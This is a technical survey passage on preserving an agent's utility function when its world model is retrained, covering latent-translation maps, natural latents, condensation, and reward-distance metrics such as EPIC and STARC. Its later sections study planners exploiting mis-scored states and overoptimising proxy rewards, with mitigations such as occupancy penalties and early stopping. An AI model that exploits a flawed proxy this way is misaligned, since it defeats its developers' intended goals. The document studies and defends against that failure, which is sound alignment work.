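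Two papers moved steering vectors from smaller language models to larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between the two models' output vectors for the same words and word fragments, and most of the moved vectors had effects similar to those of the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted an affine map between the models' latents. It also added the map's constant b to each steering vector. A steering vector is a displacement between latents, so b should cancel out, and a developer who copies this step will add the same unwanted offset to every vector.

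In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) jointly trained affine maps from a smaller model to a larger one of the same family and back. Like de Blanc, they looked for a pair of maps, and they penalized round trips that did not return to the starting point. Probes from a 70-million-parameter model worked on the translated latents of a 160-million-parameter model about as well as probes trained on the larger model directly. Vectors for switching the language of a model's answers worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

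All these experiments connect models that differ more than two versions of one world model usually would. Duan found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, mapping the new latents back to the old ones repaired old probes.

### Translation without shared observations

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that translation is sometimes possible without anchors. Their method, vec2vec, translates between different encoders' text vectors. It trains on a million passages for each encoder, with no passage in common. Separate terms in the training loss reward translations that other networks cannot distinguish from the target encoder's real vectors, that return to the original vector when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between texts.

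On new passages of the same kind as the training data, vec2vec was usually accurate. Translating from the encoder GTR to the encoder E5 was one of its harder cases. Among 8,192 candidates, the E5 vector nearest to the translated one belonged to the right passage 84% of the time. On medical records, this fell to 1%, and the right record ranked about 1,400th on average. But the cosine similarity between translated and true vectors only fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

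That similarity was not informative for E5. A simpler method that matched almost no passages correctly also reached 0.83, probably because E5 gives all texts fairly similar vectors. To interpret figures like the 0.92–0.99 in LunarLander, developers therefore also need to know how similar the latents of unrelated frames are.

Developers who have both encoders can align the latents using anchors, which are observations that both models encode, and have no reason to do without them. With some world models, alignment without anchors would fail. For example, if both models' latents follow a standard Gaussian, as LeJEPA's training encourages, every rotation of one set matches the distribution of the other equally well, and developers can find the correct rotation only by using anchors.

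### Situations missing from the anchors

Gaps in the anchors cause errors in the map, just as gaps in the stored labels cause errors in a re-fitted head. If the new model stores (level + error, error) and every anchor shows a tank with an accurate gauge, the fitted affine map with the smallest entries uses the first latent as the level. For a tank that holds 36 litres and has its float propped up by 24, the map gives a level of 60, so the tank scores 0 instead of −576.

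One recording of a propped-up float would fix the map, which would then subtract the second latent from the first. Unlike re-fitting to labels, this doesn't require anyone to score the recording, but somebody has to think of making it. Ricciardi and colleagues assume that a trained agent's own observations roughly cover the latent space. A skilled driver, however, rarely leaves the track and so rarely records the view from the grass. They suggest that making the agent explore more could help.

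Language models show the effect of poor coverage. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the latents for new neutral texts, but only 13–47% for the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Adding more anchors does not help with features that the old model never learned to represent. Developers can run an old tank model on recordings of a frozen tank, but if it never learned to represent ice, the latents it produces may be arbitrary. If so, the utility function's scores for those latents are arbitrary too, and a map that fits the recordings carries those scores into the new model.

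### Distinctions that only one model makes

When φ translates the new model's latents into old ones, it erases distinctions that only the new model makes. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest how much this may lose. Translating a smaller model's latents into a larger model's and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss by less than 1%. Translating the larger model's latents into the smaller model's and back raised the larger model's prediction loss by 1.4–13%. After an upgrade to a larger world model, φ must translate every new state from the larger model to the smaller one, the direction that loses more.

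The opposite case, where the new model merges states that the old model separated, is more dangerous because the utility may depend on the lost distinction. Suppose the old model separated tanks with 50 litres from tanks with 70, and the new model has one state for both. The two kinds are equally common, and each has an old score of −100. The least-squares map returns the average, 60 litres, which scores 0, so an undesirable state appears perfect. De Blanc's φ would return each old state with probability one half, for an expected score of −100. When one new state corresponds to several old ones, φ should return a distribution over old latents, not just their average.

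Averaging also distorts a utility when the new latents predict the old ones with a lot of noise. Suppose the level averages 50 litres in the anchors, and the new model's estimate of it has an error with the same variance as the level. The least-squares map then halves every deviation from 50, so a tank with 60 litres appears to hold 55 on average. An agent that wants 60 litres will keep about 70 in the tank. A linear utility would avoid this problem, because halving every deviation doesn't change the order of the scores.

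### Relations that are not linear

In the example from *SplitJEPA*, a re-encoding adds the square of the second latent to the first, so the old states (2, 1) and (2, 2) become (3, 1) and (6, 2). The old utility is the value of the first latent, so it is 2 for both states. If the old latents are independent standard Gaussians, unlimited anchors give the following results.

| φ | Estimate of the first old latent | Score of (3, 1) | Score of (6, 2) |
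|---|---|---|---|
| Best rotation | x′ − 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Best affine map | (x′ − 1)/3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Exact inverse | x′ − y′² | 2 | 2 |

Neither the rotation nor the affine map preserves the tie, and the affine map explains only a third of the variance in the first latent. More anchors would not help, because the error comes from the type of map.

The distant camera in CarRacing may be a real case. Agents whose encoder and controller were trained together with this camera scored 872, so their encoders captured what a driver needs. When SAPS connected those encoders to controllers trained with the close camera, the combined agents scored 714 on the standard task with green grass. Zooming out moves and shrinks everything in the picture, and an affine map may not be able to reverse the effect on the latents. Ricciardi and colleagues expect affine maps to fail when environments differ more than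 theirs did.

A neural network could learn to subtract the square in the *SplitJEPA* example. But a map that flexible can also fit the anchors even when the two models' latents don't really correspond.

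## When a translation is guaranteed and when it is empty

A flexible map can fit every anchor because the map itself computes what the new model lacks. Suppose the developers give the tank agent a cruder world model. Its latents are just the last two gauge readings, r₁ and r₂, and it predicts that the reading falls by a tenth every hour. It has no latent for the water level or the gauge error. But if the agent left the tank alone between the two readings, the current level is

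9(r₁ − r₂),

because the tank loses a tenth of its water in an hour and keeps the other nine tenths. A map that uses this formula fits every such recording exactly, including those with a propped-up float.

The map fails when the agent plans. Starting with 40 litres and an accurate gauge, the agent considers either opening the valve or propping up the float, then waiting an hour. The crude model predicts readings of 60 and then 54 for both plans. The map turns these into a level of 54 litres, which the old utility head scores at −36. This is correct for the valve, but with the float propped up, the tank would hold 32.4 litres and score −762. The agent is again indifferent between the plans, although the map has never been wrong about a real recording.

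### Testing a map by changing the latents

A stricter test changes part of a model's internal state and checks whether the output changes as it should. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use it to look for causal abstractions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

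One task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name.

To say where a network stores this variable, researchers choose an alignment map. This is an invertible function that re-encodes the activations of a layer, so that one block of the new coordinates stands for the variable. They test the map in four steps:

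1. Run the network on two sentences, one where the second person named is the giver and one where the first person is, and re-encode the activations of one layer.
2. Copy the block from the second sentence into the first.
3. Undo the re-encoding and let the network finish the first sentence.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

After the swap, the algorithm treats the giver in the mango sentence as the first person named, so it answers "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

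Developers could test a translated utility in the same way. The old encoder and utility head would be the algorithm, with the water level as its inner variable and a rounded score as its output.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that this test is empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. A perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

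- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as sentences do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions allow a map that works like a lookup table. Because the activations identify the inputs, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that lead to it. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

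Their experiments drop the assumption that the network solves the task. In one, a small network has to compare two pairs of vectors and answer yes or no. When its weights were still random, the most flexible map aligned it with the algorithm with over 80% accuracy. For the sentence task they used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models fail the task even after training, but the maps could still align them with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training.

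Even if a flexible map fits well, that is therefore no evidence that the new model contains the state the old utility referred to. A world model with random weights might pass the same test if it preserved its input, but it would be useless for planning.

### How flexible should the map be?

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in the training data. A map that had captured a variable for the giver's position shouldn't depend on who the people are.

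Restricting the map to rotations and reflections removes most of the freedom to invent a match. The largest Pythia model began to master the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of the restricted maps roughly followed the model's performance, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. This seems to favour the restricted maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that intuition formally. The restricted maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

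*Parasite Features* (2026) confirms that linearity is not a complete safeguard, because some linear maps link a variable to a feature that has no causal connection with it. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk grew when the maps could stretch the latents as well as rotate them.

A strict map can also miss a real correspondence. For example, no linear map can undo the re-encoding from *SplitJEPA* that adds the square of one latent to another. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma, and researchers disagree about how often it arises in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do store some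 that way. Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three partial remedies. Researchers can require a separate block for each variable, penalize maps that ignore a real influence, and change several variables at once. None of these rules out a map made complicated enough to pass.

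*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if an algorithm is an exact abstraction of the old model, it is also an exact abstraction of any re-encoded version. But exactness alone doesn't determine which latents represent which variable, and a utility head requires that mapping.

### Latents that a rival model must also contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which latents are certain to have a translation whatever latents the other model uses, rather than judging a map by its fit.

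They consider two agents with different latents but the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ mediates between the two parts if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, as any small patch of a bicycle's frame shows its colour. A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural, because a measurement in any region gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, observing the atoms in one region teaches us almost nothing about the atoms in a distant one.

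Their Theorem 1 states that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. Once the mediating latent's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The redundant latent can be computed from either one with the same result, so the two results are independent yet always agree. This is possible only if neither result varies. If each were equally likely to be either of two values, for example, they would differ half the time.

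Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both their latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Theorem 2 shows that the first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's exactly when the first agent's latent is natural.

Theorem 1 shows that naturalness is enough to guarantee a translation. Naturalness is also necessary, because the other agent could use X₁ as its latent. X₁ mediates trivially, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The other agent could also use X₂, for the same reason. A latent that is a function of the other agent's latent, whichever one that agent uses, must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

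If the old utility depends only on a natural latent Λ, some function f computes Λ from the new latents z′, and

U′(z′) = U(f(z′))

gives every state its old score.

### The past and the future as the two parts

Many world models meet the mediation condition if X₁ is everything the agent observes before noon and X₂ is everything it observes after noon. Such a model predicts the afternoon's observations from only its state at noon and the later actions, so the morning's observations add no further information given that state.

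If the agent leaves the tank alone, readings from either half of the day are enough to work out the tank's level and gauge error at noon, so both are redundant across the two halves. Any new model of this kind that predicts the same readings must therefore have a noon state that determines both. Wentworth and Lorell describe a similar case, in which part of a system stays the same for a long time while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The unchanging part is then approximately natural between the start and the end.

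The crude tank model fails the condition that both models make the same predictions. It predicts a second reading of 54 after somebody props up the float, whereas the old model correctly predicts 56.4. If the new model stored the same two readings but predicted the next one correctly, the map 9(r₁ − r₂) would give 32.4 litres for the propped-up float and the agent would open the valve. A map can safely do the encoder's work as long as the model's predictions are right.

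The sealed vault fails the redundancy condition. The morning's recording may show somebody putting a diamond inside, but if nobody ever opens the vault, the afternoon's observations don't depend on what it holds. A new model could leave out the diamond and predict just as well.

Some pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. For one to exist, the same quantity must be computable from each observation, and the observations must be independent once that quantity is known. The heights of a father and his adult son are correlated, but no informative quantity can be computed exactly from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone. An agent whose utility depends on the family's genes for height could not rely on the theorem.

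When a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees that the function f exists but doesn't provide it. For example, the vibrating solid's classical and quantum temperatures differ, but each determines the other, so if one is a natural latent, so is the other. An agent that uses the classical number as the true temperature without converting it still keeps the solid 28 degrees too cold. Developers therefore have to find f, for example by fitting it to anchors. The theorem gives them a reason to expect that f exists, which a good fit by a flexible map cannot do.

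### How much error a small bound allows

In practice, both conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by ε_med and redundancy by ε_red, the uncertainty about the redundant latent, given the mediating one, is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. Before she starts, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly (ε_med = 0). The redundant latent is the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of its flips were heads or tails. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always infer this median. Their average uncertainty about it is 0.058 bits, mostly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, someone who knows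 the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose here.

Even 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the latent can matter a lot for a utility. For a latent with two equally likely values, the new latents lead to the wrong value about 1.6% of the time if the uncertainty is the same in every case. If the uncertainty is concentrated in 12% of cases, where the new latents carry no information about its value, the error rate rises to 6%.

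Suppose the latent records whether a tank holds drinking water or acid, and the agent can pump the contents into a town's supply. Pumping water scores 1, pumping acid scores −1,000 and doing nothing scores 0. If the new latents indicate water with a 1.6% chance of error, pumping has an expected score of about −15. An agent whose map returns only the more likely value expects a score of 1, so it pumps. If the map returned probabilities, the agent would do nothing.

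Rare states are a greater danger. In the surgery example, one quiet patient in a thousand is awake and in pain. Someone who can't tell which patient it is has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty per patient, so a new model could completely lose the distinction between that patient and the others and still be well within a bound of 0.12 bits.

### When the new model predicts something different

Developers usually retrain a world model because they want its predictions to change. Theorem 2 allows some change, because the two models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. A tank model that has learned about ice may still make the old predictions about liquid water, and a utility for liquid water could then carry over. But if retraining changes the predictions used to define the old latent, the theorem no longer applies.

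Nearly equal predictions may not be enough either, a weakness Wentworth and Lorell raised themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. For example, suppose that in the old model two screens in a control room always show the same picture, made up of 1,000 random black or white dots. The picture is a natural latent. In the new model, there is a one in 2⁵⁰ chance that the old model is right, and otherwise the dots on the two screens are unrelated. If the old model is right, the new model's predictions are worse by at most 50 bits, which is small compared with the picture's 1,000 bits. Yet the screens have almost nothing in common in the new model, so its latents need not contain the picture.

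One commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. It is also unclear whether latents should always survive a small update, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Such a change may improve the agent's predictions, but its developers would still have a utility function with no inputs.

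*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial remedy for developers who combine several models by taking a weighted average of their predictions. If a latent stays natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. In the post's example, the models predict share prices and the latent is "market conditions". If one model returned random prices, the latent would stop being natural once that model had enough weight. Developers could define utilities on latents that pass this test, but passing gives no assurance about a future model outside the mixture.

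A looser kind of natural latent allows each part of the world to leave some uncertainty about the latent, as long as learning the other part would remove little of it. The coin's bias is an example, because 1,000 flips don't reveal it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent of this kind exists, a strict one also exists, with comparable error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe finding a fatal flaw in the first proof after about 20 hours of checking. A year later, a note on the original post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a new proof.

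### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a utility may depend on many latents, each relevant to a different part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers this case.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The best set of notebooks minimizes the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, whatever the visitor asks. The notebooks stand for latents, and the answers stand for the variables that the latents explain.

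*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is one of two from that topic: "cat" or "dog", or else "hammer" or "saw". If each word is stored whole in its own notebook, answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits, although the two words contain only 3 bits of information because they share a topic. If a separate notebook stores the topic and the others store only the choice within it, answering any question requires reading exactly as many bits as the answer contains. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation.

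Two perfect condensations need not have the same latents one by one. Suppose both models store the topic, but they number the words within it differently:

| Word | Topic | Number in model A | Number in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Animals | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | Animals | 1 | 1 |
| Hammer | Tools | 0 | 1 |
| Saw | Tools | 1 | 0 |

A utility head that returns the number gives higher scores to "dog" and "saw" in model A and to "dog" and "hammer" in model B. No function of model B's number alone restores the old scores, but a function of the number and the topic does.

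*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains Eisenstat's agreement theorem, which applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observations. A latent in one condensation, together with every latent that covers all of its observations and more, determines the corresponding set in the other, and vice versa. The paper also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. No latent is broader than the single shared one, so the two natural latents determine each other directly. In other condensations, developers have to give the translated utility the broader latents as input too, even if the old head used only the narrow one.

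Approximate condensations correspond less neatly. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat expects latents to pair up one to one if they cover clearly different sets of observations. Otherwise, a few latents in one model together determine each latent in the other. In his example, a visual scene has one latent for a tree's position and others for its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, evidence about one is also needed to locate the other. He would like to see less artificial examples of data that meet the conditions.

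Condensation also shares a limit with natural latents. Demski points out in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories assume the agents already agree on some variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Demski adds in *Condensation* that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to use the latents.

Experiments have so far tested the condensation score rather than the agreement. Kirchner computed scores for features that sparse autoencoders found in small language models. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the features' score was 86% of the way from the score for storing each observation separately to the best possible score. In a task where the shared concept was a choice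 among 50 words, a simpler method that looks for the directions of greatest variation did better than the sparse autoencoders.

Kirchner says the biggest gap is the agreement theorem, and suggests training two autoencoders from different random seeds to see whether they find the same concepts. Developers could similarly train a world model twice and check whether the latents that a utility function depends on in one run can be computed from the other run's latents.

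## Testing whether the carried utility still ranks outcomes as intended

Whichever method produced the new utility, developers should test it before an agent acts on it. They can run five tests, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: compare the two models' predictions, translate states to the other model and back, compare old and new scores, compare new scores with labels, and inspect the plans the agent now chooses.

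### Predictions and round trips

Comparing predictions requires only the two models and some recordings. It can show that the new model is too inaccurate for planning, but it doesn't test the utility head or φ. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal predictions can still have very different latents.

A round trip checks whether a new state returns to itself after translation into the old model and back, so it does involve φ. But in the sealed vault, where both models make the same predictions, maps that swap the diamond and the glass also return every state to itself. These maps pass both tests perfectly, even though they make the agent prefer glass.

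Round-trip tests, which map a state from one model to the other and back, also raise false alarms. In de Blanc's five-cell corridor, the middle cell returned to itself only 28% of the time, although the agent went to the right place under the new utility.

### Old scores and labels

Developers who still have the old encoder and head can compute the correlation between U(e_old(x)) and U′(e_new(x)) over stored observations x. If some recordings show a diamond going into a vault and others show glass, and both models' states distinguish the two cases, the swapped map gives a correlation of −1. The observations should not include the anchors used to fit φ, since a flexible map can fit those even when it is wrong elsewhere.

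A Pearson correlation of exactly 1 guarantees that choices between gambles stay the same, while a rank correlation of 1 guarantees only the order of definite outcomes.

This test treats the old scores as correct. If the old model wrongly classified a tank with a propped-up float as full and the new model doesn't, the new score is more accurate but lowers the correlation.

Labels avoid this problem if people can check what happened, for example by measuring the water with a dipstick. The developers should hold out whole kinds of situation rather than individual frames, because neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. For example, they could fit φ without any recordings of propped-up floats, then test it on those. They still can't use labels to test φ in situations that nobody thought to label.

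### The agent's plans

A planner searches for high scores, so its plans lead to the states where errors that inflate the score do the most damage. Developers can run these plans in a simulator or a safe test environment and inspect the results. The model's own predictions are not enough, because a model that mispredicts the effect of propping up the float will repeat that mistake when it predicts a plan's outcome.

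*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bad utility can still produce a good plan. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the agent prefers A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. A bad plan can also come from a correct utility if the planner fails to optimize it.

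Some researchers regard the best plan as weak evidence about a reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats agreement on the best action as a weaker measure than agreement on the whole reward structure. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) favors comparing how two reward functions rank a large and varied set of trajectories. But this comparison can miss a single mistakenly high score that a planner would find at once, so developers need to check the best plan as well.

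### One wrong state in a thousand

Suppose a new model has a thousand states whose true utilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The map φ is correct for all of them except the one with utility 0, which it sends to latents that the old encoder never produced. The old head happens to return 2 for those latents.

The true and carried utilities still have a correlation of about 0.98. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of states, or 0.2%, change order. But the planner picks the state with the highest score, which is the worthless one, and gets none of the utility it could have had. If the developers test a hundred states at random, they have a 90% chance of missing the error and finding a correlation of exactly 1.

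The LunarLander agents showed a similar gap between average agreement and results, since they landed badly even though their aligned latents matched closely.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also developed distances for reward functions that depend on actions and transitions. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores three kinds of change that never alter which policies are best in the long run:

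- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding the same constant to every reward
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 50 times the tank's gauge error. Propping up the float by 24 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 in the first hour. Every later hour brings a penalty of 120, and these penalties add up to 1,080 after discounting, so in the long run they cancel the bonus. But an agent that plans only one hour ahead counts only the bonus, so it would score the propped-up float at −576 + 1,080 = 504 and the open valve at 0. Developers therefore cannot assume that shaping is harmless if their planners look only a few steps ahead.

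EPIC removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If the reward is simply the utility of the state that the agent reaches, the correction only subtracts the average, so ρ is the ordinary correlation between the utilities. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a shortcut of this kind to evaluate predicted rewards.

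Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, provided the expected reward stays the same. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now follows the environment's transition probabilities and V is the value of each state under a fixed policy, such as random actions. It scales both results to length one and measures the distance between them. Every STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

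The STARC distance between two utilities can be 0 even when they rank outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose the agent's only two states are holding a diamond and holding glass, and every action leads to each with probability one half. All policies then do equally well under either utility, so a utility for diamonds and a utility for glass have a STARC distance of 0. Their EPIC distance is 1, because EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities. If the retrained world model includes an action that reliably produces diamonds, an agent maximizing the first utility would take that action, and an agent maximizing the second would avoid it.

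### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the value that an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total under the intended reward. If the carried reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ C × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and C is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret, so a large distance always means that some policy change favoured by the carried reward would be costly.

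Whether a distance counts as small depends on C. For a single choice among states, one STARC distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, equals the EPIC distance. The agent in the example loses everything, so C × d must be at least 1.

| Number of states, one of them wrong | Correlation | Distance | Smallest possible C | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 3 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 9 | 100% |
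| 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.0035 | 289 | 100% |

A developer who measured a distance of 0.0035 without knowing C could easily conclude that the utility was safe.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this kind of error for a maze. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true one except near one spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. On data from random movement, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a reward learned by regression. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the regression reward and −5.2 for the true one. On an expert's data, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of expert and random movement, which often went around the wall and strayed from the goal.

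The distances are more informative about typical errors. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. But when they estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a continuous environment, two equivalent rewards appeared to be 0.90 apart, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. Before relying on such estimates, a developer should measure the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it.

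*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that EPIC needs samples of most transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo et al. propose a distance, SRRD, that changes the shaping correction to cope with sparse data. They also object that STARC's value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

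*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticizes the common practice of comparing average rewards on held-out data, which misses errors among the highest rewards. The paper instead standardizes the rewards and compares their whole distributions. That comparison alone would miss a swap between the rewards for diamonds and glass if the test data contained equal numbers of each.

### Comparing utilities on different latents

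EPIC and STARC compare two functions of the same states, but the old and new utilities take different latents as input. Composing the old utility with φ gives both the same inputs. However, if the developers built the new utility as U∘φ, this would compare it with itself, and the distance would be zero even for a swapped map.

To compare the original and carried utilities, testers need observations that both world models encode, so that each utility becomes a function of the observations recorded so far. To compute a STARC distance, they must also use the same transition probabilities for both utilities, preferably those of the real environment. Otherwise the distance reflects changes in the model's predictions as well as changes in the utility.

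*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards. The old utility's scores can replace the true rewards, but the distance then measures only how closely the new utility copies the old one, including its mistakes.

### Penalizing unfamiliar states

No test covers every state, so developers can also limit how far the planner relies on the scores. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize policies that visit states and take actions that are rare under a trusted base policy. Their planner maximizes

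J(π) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where J(π) is the expected total under the imperfect reward. On the base policy's data, σ is the standard deviation of that reward and r is its correlation with the true one. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is the sum of μ²/μ_base, minus 1, where μ and μ_base are how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. For a carried utility, the stored anchors could take the place of the base policy's data.

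In the thousand-state example, suppose the base policy picks a state uniformly at random. Choosing any single state with certainty has a χ² of 999, so every state gets the same penalty. A planner that must choose one state therefore still chooses the worthless one. If the planner can randomize, the best penalized policy spreads its choices over roughly the top fifth of the states and chooses the worthless one about 5% of the time. Its expected true utility is about 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the random policy and 0 for the planner without a penalty. If the worthless state were rarer than the others in the base policy's data, its penalty would be larger.

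Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. Higher scores are better, and each is the median true reward of five training runs.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
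| Language model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, although the gain over the base policy was small in two of them. These scores are for the best of several penalty strengths, and developers who cannot observe the true reward might choose a worse one. Penalizing unusual actions alone did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin environments, because small changes in action can add up to very unusual states.

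### Limiting optimization

A planner can also choose at random among high-scoring states instead of always taking the top one. If it chooses among the hundred highest-scoring states in the example, it picks the worthless one only 1% of the time, and its expected true utility is about 0.94.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards increasingly hard in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. To prevent this, they stop optimizing when a further change in behaviour gains too little imperfect reward. If the angle between the imperfect and true rewards is at most θ, the threshold is sin θ times the steepest possible gain. A correlation of 0.976, as in the thousand-state example, corresponds to an angle of 12.5°, so the threshold would be 22% of the steepest gain.

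This rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it reduced reward by 10–44% on average, depending on the environment. If the developers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Planning for the worst case

Developers could fit several maps, for example on different sets of anchors, and have the planner rate each plan by the lowest score any map gives it. In the example, adding a second map that is correct for every state would make the planner choose the best state. This does not help if all the maps share the error, as they might if no anchor showed a propped-up float.

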